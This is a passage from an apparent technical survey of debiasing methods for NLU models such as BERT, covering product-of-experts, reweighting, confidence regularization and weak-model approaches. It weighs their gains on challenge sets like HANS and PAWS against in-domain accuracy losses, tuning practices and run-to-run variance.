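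Another reimplementation, in Mendelson and Belinkov's *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021), found no improvement on FEVER-Symmetric. Accuracy averaged over five runs was 56.2% with confidence regularization and 56.0% with ordinary training. On the non-entailment pairs in HANS, confidence regularization raised accuracy from 38.9% to 53.2% where the hypothesis only reuses the premise's words, and from 6.5% to 18.4% where it copies a contiguous stretch. The first gain is smaller than the ordinary model's spread of 18.8 points. Mendelson and Belinkov obtained their bias weights from a BERT trained on a small part of the data, and they note that PoE and DFL failed to converge with such a model. Their FEVER result may therefore reflect a poor bias-only model more than a weakness of the soft targets.

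A gain on HANS also may not carry over to other inference datasets. In the follow-up paper *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) took MNLI models trained with confidence regularization against word overlap and tested them on four other datasets without further tuning. The models had kept their accuracy on MNLI, and they gained 1.2 points on SICK and 1.4 on SciTail. But they lost 0.5 points on RTE, a collection of older entailment tests, and 0.6 on the diagnostic set of the GLUE benchmark.

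Later methods also change the training target. *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (2021) combines two measures of how strongly an example encourages shortcut use to make the teacher less confident. *Mitigating Shortcuts in Language Models with Soft Label Encoding* (He, Deng and colleagues, 2023) adds an extra class to the target. The more an example encourages shortcut use, the more probability this class receives and the less the real labels receive. The paper describes in-domain accuracy as satisfactory, but *DBR* lists the method at 81.2% on MNLI, below ordinary BERT's 84.5%, and at 87.5% on FEVER, above BERT's 85.6%. As with confidence regularization, the effect on in-domain accuracy appears to depend on the dataset.

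Lyu and colleagues' method, debiasing contrastive learning, keeps the ordinary labels and adds a loss on the model's internal representations. The loss pulls together examples that share a label but differ in their biased features, and pushes apart examples with similar biased features but different labels. In their experiments, the method matched ordinary BERT's in-domain accuracy on all three datasets and beat confidence regularization on every challenge set, scoring 68.3% on HANS. The HANS score ranged from 64.9% to 68.3% depending on the threshold used to select examples. Lyu and colleagues report their main result at the threshold with the best HANS score, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated.

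PoE can also keep most in-domain accuracy without changing the target. Xiong and colleagues' PoE with a calibrated bias-only model came close to the original result for confidence regularization on both MNLI and HANS. *UNMASK* (2026), a more recent comparison, found that PoE and a variant of it kept BERT within 1.2 points of ordinary training on MNLI. The variant raised accuracy on HANS by 12.6 points, to 65.0%, with a spread of 4.4 points between runs.

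## What happens when the bias is not known in advance?

A hand-built bias-only model requires someone to find the cue first, and a new dataset may have cues that nobody has noticed. From 2020 on, researchers tried replacing the hand-built model with a general weak model that receives the whole input and no information about the cue. They relied on models' tendency to learn surface cues before they learn the task. This raised accuracy on HANS about as much as a word-overlap model did, but at first it lowered in-domain accuracy more. With PoE, BERT lost 3 to 4 points on MNLI, compared with 0.3 to 1.5 points when researchers targeted word overlap directly. Other versions reduced the loss to between 1 and 2 points.

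### Weak models learn the cue first

In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama and colleagues tested the idea with an artificial cue, a digit placed in front of the hypothesis in 30% of MNLI's training pairs. Each digit stood for a label and matched the pair's label in 60% to 90% of these cases, depending on the run. The test pairs all had a digit. Early in training, BERT was right on nearly 100% of the test pairs with a matching digit and almost none of those with a misleading one.

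BERT learned the task later in training. With 90% matching digits, it ended training at 61.7% accuracy on the misleading pairs and 97.1% on the matching ones. With 60% matching digits, it ended at 78.5% and 90.9%. A barely trained BERT is therefore a much better stand-in for a bias-only model than a fully trained one.

Natural cues are less obvious than a digit, but weak models pick them up too. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters, on all of MNLI. Their main model, BERT, has 110 million. On HANS, TinyBERT was right on 99.8% of the entailment pairs and 0.4% of the others, so it almost always followed the overlap rule. Sanh and colleagues also read 1,000 training examples that TinyBERT got wrong with high confidence. It had predicted contradiction for 46% of them, nearly always when the hypothesis contained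 a negation, and entailment for another 51%, mostly when the two sentences shared at least five words. The researchers were looking for these two cues, so the count could easily miss others. They did notice that words such as "dull" and "boring" often led to a prediction of contradiction.

Utama and colleagues checked whether a BERT trained on a small random sample of MNLI picks up the same cues every time. Over ten runs, such models were right on 79% to 85% of the examples that a word-overlap model can label, and on 56% to 59% of the rest. When a hypothesis-only model defined the split, the figures were 72% to 77% and 48% to 50%. One run learned nothing and scored 33%, but such a run is easy to spot and repeat. The lower figures matter for the in-domain cost because a score near 50% on examples that the hypothesis cue gets wrong is well above the 33% expected from guessing, so these models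 also use other information, which may be another cue or real evidence.

### Five ways to get a weak model

The simplest choice of weak model would be an early checkpoint of the main model, but Utama and colleagues found that its confidence was too low, with most predictions at a probability of about 0.4. Training for several epochs on a tiny sample made it far more confident. They used 2,000 examples and three epochs for MNLI, and 500 examples and four or five epochs for QQP and FEVER. They chose these settings so that, on the training examples left out of the sample, accuracy was about 60% to 70% and more than 90% of predictions had a confidence above 0.9. Choosing settings this way doesn't require a challenge set. They then used the weak model's probabilities in reweighting, PoE and confidence regularization, in place of those from a hand-built bias-only model. They call this self-debiasing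 because both models have the same architecture.

Sanh and colleagues limited the model's size instead of its data. They froze the fine-tuned TinyBERT and trained BERT with PoE, and in a second version they added some of the ordinary cross-entropy loss:

$$L = L_{\text{PoE}} + 0.3\, L_{\text{CE}}.$$

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, trained a small and a large model together. For MNLI, the small one is a word-matching network based on Decomposable Attention. With $p$ for the large model's output, $b$ for the small model's and $\pi$ for the label frequencies, the loss is

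$$L = -\log \hat{p}_y - w \log \hat{b}_y, \qquad \hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p + \log b + \log \pi), \qquad \hat{b} = \mathrm{softmax}(\log b + \log \pi).$$

Both models could learn a simple cue, but the second term, with $w = 0.2$, rewards the small model for learning it. The large model then gains little from learning it too. To separate the two further, Clark and colleagues fit a small classifier to each model's output in every batch, so that each predicts the label as well as it can alone, before multiplying the predictions. Information present in both outputs would count twice, as in joint PoE, so training tends to remove it from one of them. On MNLI this step changed scores by at most 0.3 points on any test.

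Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, needed no separate weak model. They put a small classifier on the third of BERT's twelve layers, because the lower layers mainly encode words and syntax. Both models train at once and weight each other's examples:

$$w_{\text{main}} = \begin{cases} 1 - b_y & \text{if } b_y > 0.8\\ 1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad\qquad w_{\text{bias}} = \begin{cases} p_y & \text{if } p_y < 0.5\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

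An example keeps its full weight unless the small classifier's confidence in the right label exceeds the threshold of 0.8. The other rule stops the small classifier from learning examples that are still hard for the main model. Ghaddar and colleagues also add random noise to the third layer's output during training, with more noise on the words to which the small classifier assigns the most attention.

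*Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) changes how the weak model learns. With a softmax over three labels, lowering the probability of one label has to raise another's, which can produce confidence that no cue supports. In the paper's experiments on MNLI and FEVER, models trained this way were slower to grow confident on biased examples than models trained on yes/no questions, and quicker on anti-biased ones. The method therefore trains one yes/no classifier, or bias expert, for each label. Let $s_i$ be expert $i$'s probability that an example has label $i$, and $q$ the probability that an ordinary TinyBERT gives to the right label. For one example, up to constants that balance the classes, the expert's loss is

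$$L_i = \begin{cases} -\,q^{\alpha} \log s_i & \text{if } y = i\\ -\,(1-q)^{\alpha} \log (1 - s_i) & \text{if } y \neq i.\end{cases}$$

Each expert's training thus gives more weight to easy examples of its own label and hard examples of the others. The emphasis is mild, since with the MNLI setting of $\alpha = 0.2$, an example of the expert's own label has a weight of 0.98 if $q$ is 0.9 and 0.63 if $q$ is 0.1. The experts then serve as the bias-only model in Sanh and colleagues' mix of PoE and ordinary loss.

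### Is the in-domain cost larger?

The next table compares Utama and colleagues' weak model with a hand-built model of word overlap. MNLI and HANS scores are percentage accuracies. QQP and PAWS scores are the mean of the F1 scores on duplicates and non-duplicates. "Annealed" refers to a schedule, described below, that restores some weight to biased examples.

| Training | Bias-only model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
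|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 84.5 | 61.5 | 90.4 | 33.2 |
| Reweighting | Word overlap | 83.5 | 69.2 | 88.7 | 50.5 |
| Reweighting | Weak BERT | 81.4 | 68.6 | 81.2 | 56.8 |
| Reweighting | Weak BERT, annealed | 82.3 | 69.7 | 84.0 | 54.1 |
| PoE | Word overlap | 82.9 | 67.9 | 87.9 | 55.8 |
| PoE | Weak BERT | 80.7 | 68.5 | 82.6 | 56.8 |
| PoE | Weak BERT, annealed | 81.9 | 66.8 | 85.0 | 53.6 |
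| Confidence regularization | Word overlap | 84.5 | 69.1 | 88.2 | 40.0 |
| Confidence regularization | Weak BERT | 83.9 | 67.7 | 87.3 | 41.2 |
| Confidence regularization | Weak BERT, annealed | 84.3 | 67.1 | 88.2 | 38.8 |

The comparison is cleanest on QQP, because Utama and colleagues ran all the models themselves. PoE lowered the QQP score by about 2.5 points with the overlap model and almost 8 with the weak BERT, which gained one more point on PAWS than the overlap model did. Reweighting lowered it by less than 2 points with the overlap model and more than 9 with the weak BERT, though it also gained more on PAWS. Reweighting with the weak BERT cut the F1 score on QQP duplicates from 87.9 to 75.7. The weak model also made BERT predict "duplicate" too rarely on PAWS, where the F1 score on duplicates fell by about five points with both methods.

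The overlap results on MNLI and HANS come from earlier papers with slightly different baselines, so each loss is measured against its own baseline. Reweighting lowered MNLI accuracy by 0.7 points with the overlap model and by 3.1 here, while PoE lowered it by 1.3 and 3.8. The gains on HANS were about the same. Confidence regularization again lost the least, at 0.6 points.

With the weak BERT, PoE lost only 0.2 points from the 85.6% baseline on FEVER, while reweighting gained 1.6 and confidence regularization gained 2.3. All three raised accuracy on the symmetric pairs by 2 to 3 points. Utama and colleagues compare these results with a known-bias PoE score of 66.2% on those pairs, taken from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues. But ordinary BERT scored 56.5% in that earlier experiment and 63.1% in Utama and colleagues' own, so the two test sets probably differ, and the comparison is weak evidence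 about whether the known bias worked better.

The paired scores for the other four methods are below, in per cent. SQuAD scores are F1, and the HANS scores for TinyBERT are averages over the two labels.

| Tests | Method | In-domain | Out-of-domain | Cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, HANS | TinyBERT, PoE | 84.52 → 81.35 | 62.43 → 68.77 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| MNLI, HANS | TinyBERT, PoE and ordinary loss | 84.52 → 83.32 | 62.43 → 67.93 | 1.2 | 5.5 |
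| MNLI, HANS | Mixed capacity ensemble | 84.28 → 83.28 | 61.04 → 64.43 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| MNLI, HANS | BERT's lower layers | 84.5 → 83.2 | 62.4 → 71.2 | 1.3 | 8.8 |
| MNLI, HANS | Bias experts | 84.5 → 82.7 | 62.4 → 72.6 | 1.8 | 10.2 |
| MNLI, MNLI-hard | TinyBERT, PoE | 84.52 → 81.35 | 76.96 → 76.54 | 3.2 | −0.4 |
| MNLI, MNLI-hard | TinyBERT, PoE and ordinary loss | 84.52 → 83.32 | 76.96 → 77.63 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
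| MNLI, MNLI-hard | Mixed capacity ensemble | 84.28 → 83.28 | 75.62 → 77.58 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| FEVER, FEVER-Symmetric | TinyBERT, PoE | 85.61 → 81.97 | 55.13 → 59.95 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| FEVER, FEVER-Symmetric | TinyBERT, PoE and ordinary loss | 85.61 → 85.29 | 55.13 → 57.86 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| FEVER, FEVER-Symmetric | BERT's lower layers | 85.6 → 86.9 | 55.1 → 63.8 | −1.3 | 8.7 |
| FEVER, FEVER-Symmetric | Bias experts | 85.6 → 85.6 | 63.1 → 68.1 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
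| QQP, PAWS | BERT's lower layers | 91.0 → 90.2 | 33.5 → 46.5 | 0.8 | 13.0 |
| QQP, PAWS | Bias experts | 91.0 → 86.8 | 33.5 → 58.1 | 4.2 | 24.6 |
| SQuAD, Adversarial SQuAD | TinyBERT, PoE | 88.68 → 83.11 | 53.98 → 54.92 | 5.6 | 0.9 |
| SQuAD, Adversarial SQuAD | TinyBERT, PoE and ordinary loss | 88.68 → 86.49 | 53.98 → 56.80 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

Sanh and colleagues' PoE result on MNLI is close to Utama and colleagues', although the two built their weak models differently. Both lost more than 3 points of in-domain accuracy. The later methods did better on HANS and lost less in-domain accuracy, and a single setting of the lower-layers method worked on all three tasks. On QQP, bias experts lost over 4 points in-domain and scored 58.1% on PAWS, below the 69% from always answering "non-duplicate".

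Ghaddar and colleagues chose their settings using the challenge sets, and Clark and colleagues chose $w$ using development data with the same shift as the challenge sets. Both groups then kept one setting for every task. This tuning would not be possible with a truly unknown bias, so both groups' results are probably somewhat optimistic. Utama and colleagues chose their settings using only the training data, which makes theirs the more realistic test of handling a bias not known in advance.

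In the mixed capacity experiments, however, in-domain accuracy fell less when the bias was not known in advance. The mixed capacity ensemble lost 1.0 point, while BERT trained against a known hypothesis-only bias lost 7.4, scoring 76.90% in domain and 79.78% on MNLI-hard. This doesn't show that an unknown bias leads to a smaller loss, because the known-bias model used learned-mixin +H, which had also lost far more in domain than PoE in Utama and colleagues' experiments with hypothesis cues. The ensemble also gained less than half as much on MNLI-hard, and Clark and colleagues suggest that it may have removed only part of the bias.

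### Why a general weak model costs more

A word-overlap model can be confident only where there is overlap, but a general weak model can also be confident about examples that are merely easy. The main model then learns less from every example the weak model is confident about. Utama and colleagues give this explanation for their larger losses of in-domain accuracy, and the rule they used to select the weak model suggests how large the effect is. The weak model had to be right on at least 61% of MNLI's development examples, with a confidence above 0.9 on more than 90% of its predictions. If it was as accurate and confident on the training set, it was confidently right on at least half of it, and reweighting leaves each of those examples less than a tenth of its weight. By comparison, their overlap model gave the right label a probability above 0.8 on only 12% of MNLI.

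Ghaddar and colleagues' small classifier gave the right label a probability above 0.8 on 18% of MNLI, and their main model lost 1.3 points. The three losses, all from forms of reweighting, rise with the share of examples affected: 0.7 points at 12%, 1.3 at 18% and 3.1 at half or more. The losses come from different papers with different bias-only models, so the pattern is only suggestive.

An ablation by Ghaddar and colleagues is better evidence because it changes one thing at a time. They trained the small classifier on all examples at full weight, including those that were still hard for the main model. The table shows the share of training examples for which the small classifier then gave the right label a probability above 0.8, along with the main model's scores.

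| Training data | Small classifier's weighting | Share above 0.8 | In-domain | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | With | 18% | 83.2 | 71.2 |
| MNLI | Without | 23% | 81.5 | 64.6 |
| FEVER | With | 16% | 86.9 | 63.8 |
| FEVER | Without | 28% | 83.9 | 60.3 |
| QQP | With | 30% | 90.2 | 46.5 |
| QQP | Without | 44% | 89.3 | 39.7 |

On every task, accuracy on both tests was lower when the classifier recognised a larger share of the examples. Which examples it recognises seems to matter as well as how many, since accuracy on HANS fell 6.6 points when it recognised five percentage points more of MNLI. One contradiction pairs a sentence about a man whose knees were bothering him with "He was in tip-top condition". No simple cue reveals the label, but the unweighted classifier gave the correct label a probability of 0.77. With weighting, the probability was close to zero, and the main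 model could use the pair at full weight.

Sanh and colleagues found an extreme case of over-correction when they varied the size of the weak model from 4.4 to 41.4 million parameters. As the weak model grew, BERT's accuracy on the non-entailment pairs of HANS rose up to a point, while its MNLI accuracy dropped slightly at first and then sharply. With the largest weak model, BERT scored 97% on the non-entailment pairs, but 3% on the entailment pairs and 28% on MNLI. The mean of the two HANS scores is 50%, which a model that never answers "entailment" would also get. The MNLI score is below the majority baseline of 35.4%, so BERT had learned to contradict a weak model that was usually right, rather than merely learning too little.

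Clark and colleagues ran into the same problem when they first trained their small model alone and froze it, as in the 2019 ensemble methods. The large model always did poorly, sometimes close to random guessing, and they think the small model had learned far more than the bias. Their small model for MNLI is a version of Decomposable Attention, which reached 72.2% in He and colleagues' experiments, compared with 67% for TinyBERT. The range of useful weak models may therefore be narrow. Joint training widens it, because the large model can learn complex patterns before the small one does. But when both models had the same capacity, the results of joint training were often worse than with no debiasing.

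### Giving biased examples some of their weight back

To recover in-domain accuracy, Utama and colleagues gradually flatten the weak model's probabilities during training. This is the annealing in the table above. At step $t$ of $T$, the probabilities become

$$b_k^{(t)} = \frac{b_k^{\,\alpha_t}}{\sum_j b_j^{\,\alpha_t}}, \qquad \alpha_t = 1 - t\,\frac{1-a}{T}.$$

The exponent falls from 1 to a minimum of $a$, which they set to 0.8. If $a$ were 0, the probabilities would end up uniform and PoE would become ordinary training. At 0.8 the change is small. In the running example, the bias-only model's probability for contradiction falls from 0.90 to 0.83 by the last step, and the example's weight under reweighting rises from 0.10 to 0.17.

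On MNLI, annealing recovered 1.2 of the 3.8 points lost with PoE, 0.9 of the 3.1 lost with reweighting, and 0.4 of the 0.6 lost with confidence regularization. On HANS, it lowered PoE's score by 1.7 points and confidence regularization's by 0.6, but raised reweighting's by 1.1. On QQP, PoE and reweighting recovered between 2 and 3 points and lost about as much on PAWS. Scores on FEVER, where there was little to recover, changed by half a point or less. Lowering the annealing minimum, $a$, brings the bias back. With reweighting on QQP, Utama and colleagues found that the trade-off remained reasonable down to 0.6, but at 0 the model behaved like ordinary BERT. The main model can therefore still learn the cue near the end of training if the loss doesn't discourage it.

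Utama and colleagues attribute the recovery to the larger amount of usable training data. Calibration could also explain part of it, because raising probabilities to the power of 0.8 is the same as applying a temperature of 1.25, the kind of correction that Xiong and colleagues used on overconfident bias-only models. Utama and colleagues' weak model was overconfident. It was right on at most 65% of MNLI's development examples, so if it met the selection rule there, at least a quarter of its predictions were wrong with a confidence above 0.9. They deliberately chose such a model to separate biased examples from the rest, but never tested whether calibrating it would work as well as annealing.

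Adding the ordinary training loss has a similar effect. In Sanh and colleagues' experiments, it recovered 2.0 points on MNLI but lowered HANS accuracy by 0.8. The HANS average changed little because large changes on the two labels nearly cancelled out. PoE alone had cut BERT's accuracy on the entailment pairs from 98% to 81%, and adding the ordinary loss raised it to 95%, but accuracy on the non-entailment pairs fell from 56% to 41%. On SQuAD, the ordinary loss improved both scores. TinyBERT's F1 score there was only 41, and Sanh and colleagues suspect that much of what it did learn was useful.

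Training the bias experts for longer raises the main model's accuracy on HANS but lowers it on MNLI. When the experts were trained for 2,000 steps, the main model scored 83.8% on MNLI and 68.0% on HANS. After 10,000 steps, it scored 83.3% and 71.0%, and after full training 82.7% and 72.6%. With the shortest training, the main model lost 0.7 points on MNLI and gained 5.6 on HANS. Reweighting with a known overlap bias gave about the same loss and a slightly larger gain. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* acknowledges that its highest challenge-set scores came with lower in-domain accuracy, and warns of more errors on typical cases in uses such as medical imaging.

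Clark and colleagues restore useful information at test time instead. In visual question answering, a question beginning "How many" needs a number, and a small model can learn that without looking at the image. They therefore use the small model to rule out answers it assigns a very low probability, and the large model chooses among the rest. On VQA-CP, this raised in-domain accuracy from 72.72% to 74.03% and out-of-domain accuracy from 66.10% to 68.44%, compared with 76.95% in-domain and 57.65% out-of-domain for ordinary training. These gains suggest that part of the in-domain loss came from discarding unbiased evidence. The method suits tasks with many possible answers, and they didn't use it for NLI, which has only three labels.

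### Other datasets

A general weak model should protect against several cues at once, and Utama and colleagues found some evidence of this when they tested confidence regularization on four other inference datasets. The version with the weak BERT raised accuracy on all four, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, with an average gain of 1.1. The version that targeted word overlap had mixed results and an average gain of 0.4 points.

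Sanh and colleagues had mixed results when they trained on SNLI. PoE with TinyBERT raised accuracy by 4.4 points on SciTail and 4.6 on SPR, but lowered it by 6.1 on the GLUE diagnostic set and 3.1 on SNLI-hard. Adding ordinary loss changed the drop on SNLI-hard to a gain of 0.8 points and reduced the drop on the diagnostic set to 2.1. They tuned the weight of that loss separately for each dataset, using its development data.

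## Do better challenge-set scores mean that the model has stopped using the bias?

Better challenge-set scores alone don't show that the model has stopped using the bias. Scores can also rise because the model gives one answer more often, because researchers tuned the method on the challenge set, or because a training run turned out well by chance. The average gains on HANS are too large to be chance, but part of them comes from a change in the model's default answer. Most debiased models also still represent the cue, and it is usually easier to extract from them than from an ordinary model.

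### Gaining by changing the default answer

Some papers report HANS accuracy only on the non-entailed pairs, where the overlap rule gives the wrong answer. A model that never answers "entailment" would score 100% on these pairs without comparing the sentences. Including the entailed pairs would reveal this extreme case, because the model's score would fall to 50%.

Clark and colleagues report HANS accuracy by label, averaged over eight runs. The table shows BERT's accuracy in per cent, first over all three HANS rules and then for the pairs whose hypothesis merely reuses the premise's words.

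| Training | All rules, entailed | All rules, not entailed | All rules, mean | Same words, entailed | Same words, not entailed | Same words, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4 | 26.4 | 62.4 | 96.3 | 49.0 | 72.7 |
| Reweighting | 77.7 | 60.6 | 69.2 | 67.9 | 77.4 | 72.7 |
| PoE | 64.7 | 71.2 | 67.9 | 53.7 | 81.3 | 67.5 |
| Learned-mixin +H | 96.1 | 36.2 | 66.1 | 92.0 | 65.0 | 78.5 |

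On the same-words pairs, PoE raised accuracy by 32 points when the premise does not entail the hypothesis and lowered it by 43 points when it does. Mean accuracy fell by 5 points, but a paper that reported only the non-entailed pairs would show a large gain. Reweighting left the mean unchanged. The overall gains from PoE and reweighting came from the other two rules, where ordinary BERT had answered "entailment" nearly every time. Learned-mixin +H had the smallest overall gain of the three, but it lost very little accuracy on the entailed pairs.

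The older recurrent network in the same experiments answered "entailment" less often without becoming much better at the task. With learned-mixin +H, its accuracy rose from 3% to 48% on non-entailed pairs but fell from 98% to 58% on entailed ones, so its mean accuracy rose only from 50.6% to 53.4%. A model that guessed "entailment" at random 55% of the time would score 55% on entailed pairs and 45% on non-entailed ones. The same kind of shift accounts for much of PoE's gain on PAWS, where accuracy on duplicates fell sharply.

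Even the mean accuracy over both labels can rise just because a model answers "entailment" less readily. Suppose an ordinary model gives entailed pairs a 95% probability of entailment and non-entailed pairs 70%. It answers "entailment" every time and scores 50%. If debiasing lowers both probabilities by 30 points, to 65% and 40%, the score rises to 100%, although the model separates the two kinds of pair no better than before. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare both models at their best cut-offs or use a measure that doesn't depend on the cut-off. Clark and colleagues' scores are accuracies at the usual cut-off, so they can't rule it out.

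Changing a model's default answer still helps on data that resembles the challenge set. But a model can do this without learning to compare the sentences, and the change lowers accuracy on ordinary data wherever the old default was right.

### Tuning on the challenge set

Clark and colleagues lacked suitable development data, so they chose the strength of learned-mixin +H's entropy penalty on the test sets, as earlier work on visual question answering had done. This can inflate the reported gain by chance. If five settings are equally good and their measured scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will on average be about 2.3 points too high. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tried five exponents for DFL on HANS, and the best one beat their default by 2.7 points. They averaged four runs, with a spread of 1.4 points at the chosen exponent, so chance probably explains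 less than one point of that gain.

Most of the advantage comes from fitting the method to the test. The exponent that works best on HANS suits data in which the overlap rule fails half the time, but nobody knows in advance how often a cue will fail in unknown data. A setting tuned on HANS also may not suit another bias, as Utama and colleagues found when they used the HANS penalty against hypothesis cues. PoE and plain reweighting avoid this problem because they have nothing to tune.

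Teney and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found the practice to be nearly universal on VQA-CP, which has no official validation set. They also showed how much a method can gain from knowing how the test set was built. In VQA-CP, questions with the same opening words and the same answer form a group, and each group goes entirely into training or entirely into test. Answers that are common for a type of question in training are therefore rare in the test set, which roughly inverts the distribution.

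Teney and colleagues exploited this with a baseline that does not use the image. For each of the 65 question types, it counts how often each answer occurs in training, then draws an answer at random, with rarer answers more likely. It scored 83.3% on yes/no questions and 49.3% on questions about numbers, compared with 43.0% and 12.2% for an ordinary trained model. The best published scores in their comparison were 72.8% and 31.1%, both from versions of learned-mixin. On all other questions, which have about a thousand possible answers, the random baseline scored almost zero.

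They also tested a method much closer to the published ones. It pairs each question with a random image and penalises the model for still giving the right answer, much like the random-premise method for NLI. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Open questions" are those whose answer is not yes, no or a number.

| Training | VQA-CP, in-domain | VQA-CP, out-of-domain | Out-of-domain, open questions | VQA v2, after retraining |
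|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.7 | 38.8 | 44.0 | 59.9 |
| Random images, penalty weight 5 | 59.3 | 51.2 | 46.0 | 59.2 |
| Random images, penalty weight 12 | 54.2 | 55.4 | 44.2 | 57.2 |
| Random answers, inverted | 24.4 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 27.5 |

A weight of 12 gave the highest overall test accuracy. With that weight, the model gained 16.6 points out of domain but almost nothing on open questions, and it lost 10.5 points in domain. With a weight of 5, it gained 2 points on open questions and lost about half as much in domain. Choosing the weight by accuracy on the test set would therefore select the model that had learned to reverse common answers instead of the one that had probably improved.

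The last column shows how papers on VQA-CP came to understate the loss of in-domain accuracy. Researchers usually retrained their model on VQA v2, whose answers are more evenly balanced, and reported its accuracy there as the in-domain score. By this measure, the loss with a weight of 12 is only 2.7 points, about a quarter of the loss on held-out data from the VQA-CP training set. In Teney and colleagues' comparison, the in-domain score for Ramakrishnan and colleagues comes from VQA v2, which may partly explain why they reported much smaller losses than Grand and Belinkov did with the same adversarial technique. Teney and colleagues recommend holding out 8,000 training examples and testing the same model on both in-domain and out-of-domain data.

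The problem occurs in more than one dataset. *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021) tested methods on images and visual questions and found that the results depended heavily on the data used for tuning.

### Differences between training runs

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times without debiasing, changing only the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. The 100 models all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, and pairs of models agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average.

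Scores were reasonably consistent in five of the six main HANS categories. In the sixth, where the hypothesis reorders the premise's words and does not follow from it, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. For the simplest kind of pair in that category, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", it ranged from 0% to 66%.

That category makes up a sixth of HANS, so its 50-point range alone can move the overall score by about 8 points. PoE's largest gain in the BERT comparisons was 8.1 points, in Utama and colleagues' experiments. Comparing one ordinary run with one debiased run therefore provides very little evidence about the effect of debiasing.

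Averages over several runs are more reliable. Utama and colleagues' gain of 8.1 points, from five runs of each model, has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' gain of 4.4 points, from four runs, has a standard error of about 1.0. Chance is unlikely to explain gains that large, but it could easily explain a difference of a point or two between methods, and most rankings of methods on HANS are based on differences that small.

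A loss of in-domain accuracy is easier to establish than a gain on a challenge set. A debiased BERT that scores 82% on MNLI does worse than all 100 of McCoy and colleagues' ordinary models, but an ordinary model could score 65% on HANS through a lucky training run.

The variation is more than random error on individual examples. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes follow-up work by Juneja and colleagues, who grouped the same 100 models by the region of low training loss each had reached. The groups were essentially the same as those formed by sorting on HANS scores. Some models apparently used a strategy close to a bag of words, and others used one that involves syntax. If so, a debiasing method could raise the average HANS score by steering more runs into the better region, without much changing the models that would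 have reached it anyway. Scores for each run would help show whether this happens, but debiasing papers usually give only a mean and a standard deviation.

### Other datasets and other biases

A model that has stopped using SNLI's cues should do better on inference data that lacks them. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested debiased BERT models on ten such datasets and found an average gain of a little over one point. But they could pick the best of seven debiasing strengths for each dataset, and ordinary BERT has no such setting to tune. Runs of the same model can differ widely out of domain, so picking the best of seven ordinary BERT runs might also have produced a gain, but they don't report that comparison.

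They ran the same test with InferSent, the older network. Across all twelve sets, PoE gained 1.7 points on average and DFL gained 1.4. More than a third of each gain came from SPR, the dataset on semantic roles, where PoE raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50.5%. SPR has two labels, so PoE only brought the model up to the level of random guessing. Without SPR, both averages are slightly below one point. DFL also lost 1.9 points on the GLUE diagnostic set, and PoE lost 1.1 on SciTail, the dataset where it had helped BERT most.

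For comparison, they reimplemented the two adversarial methods of Belinkov and colleagues, which did worse than ordinary training on average. But their table lists identical scores for the two methods on all twelve datasets, so at least one column is probably wrong.

In their BERT experiments, removing one bias had little effect on the other. With both PoE and DFL, debiasing against hypothesis cues lowered accuracy on HANS by less than 2 points, and debiasing against word overlap raised accuracy on the hard subset of mismatched MNLI by less than half a point. Ordinary BERT's HANS score varied by 1.9 points between runs, so the drop on HANS isn't evidence that fixing one bias worsened the other. The results do show that a gain on one challenge set doesn't mean the model is robust in general.

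The evidence of harm comes from other settings. Khani and Liang proved for linear regression that removing one spurious feature can make a model more vulnerable to others. Shrestha and colleagues built Biased MNIST, a set of digit images with several misleading cues in each. They found that mitigation methods relied on hidden biases and could not handle many biases at once.

*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) reports a similar effect for social bias. It tested four methods on ten language models and measured stereotypes about gender, profession, religion and race. Reducing one kind of stereotype often strengthened another, and in most runs the model became worse overall. The four methods edit or steer a trained model instead of changing its training loss, so the result is only a reason to test for such side effects in PoE and similar methods.

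### What the model still represents

Researchers hope that a model trained not to rely on a spurious feature will instead learn useful representations for the task (Ravichander, Stacey and Rei, 2023, *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*). A challenge-set score cannot confirm this, because it depends only on the model's final answers. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore examined the representations themselves.

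They trained BERT in the ordinary way and with several debiasing methods, froze each model, and took the vector it computes for a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. They then trained small linear classifiers, called probes, to detect biased features from this vector. One probe predicted whether the hypothesis contains any of 27 negative words. Others predicted whether all its words appear in the premise, or whether it copies a stretch of the premise. Half of the examples in each probing dataset had the feature, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

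Probe accuracy alone can mislead, because a classifier with enough data may dig out information that is barely there. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore also measured how quickly the probe learns. Imagine sending someone the correct answers for $n$ examples as compactly as possible. Without any information about the examples, each yes/no answer takes one bit. With a probe, the sender can encode the answers it finds likely in fewer bits. The sender trains a probe on the first 2% of the data, uses it to encode the next small portion, retrains it on everything sent so far, and continues to the end. If the total is $L_{\text{online}}$ bits, the compression is

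$$C = \frac{n}{L_{\text{online}}}.$$

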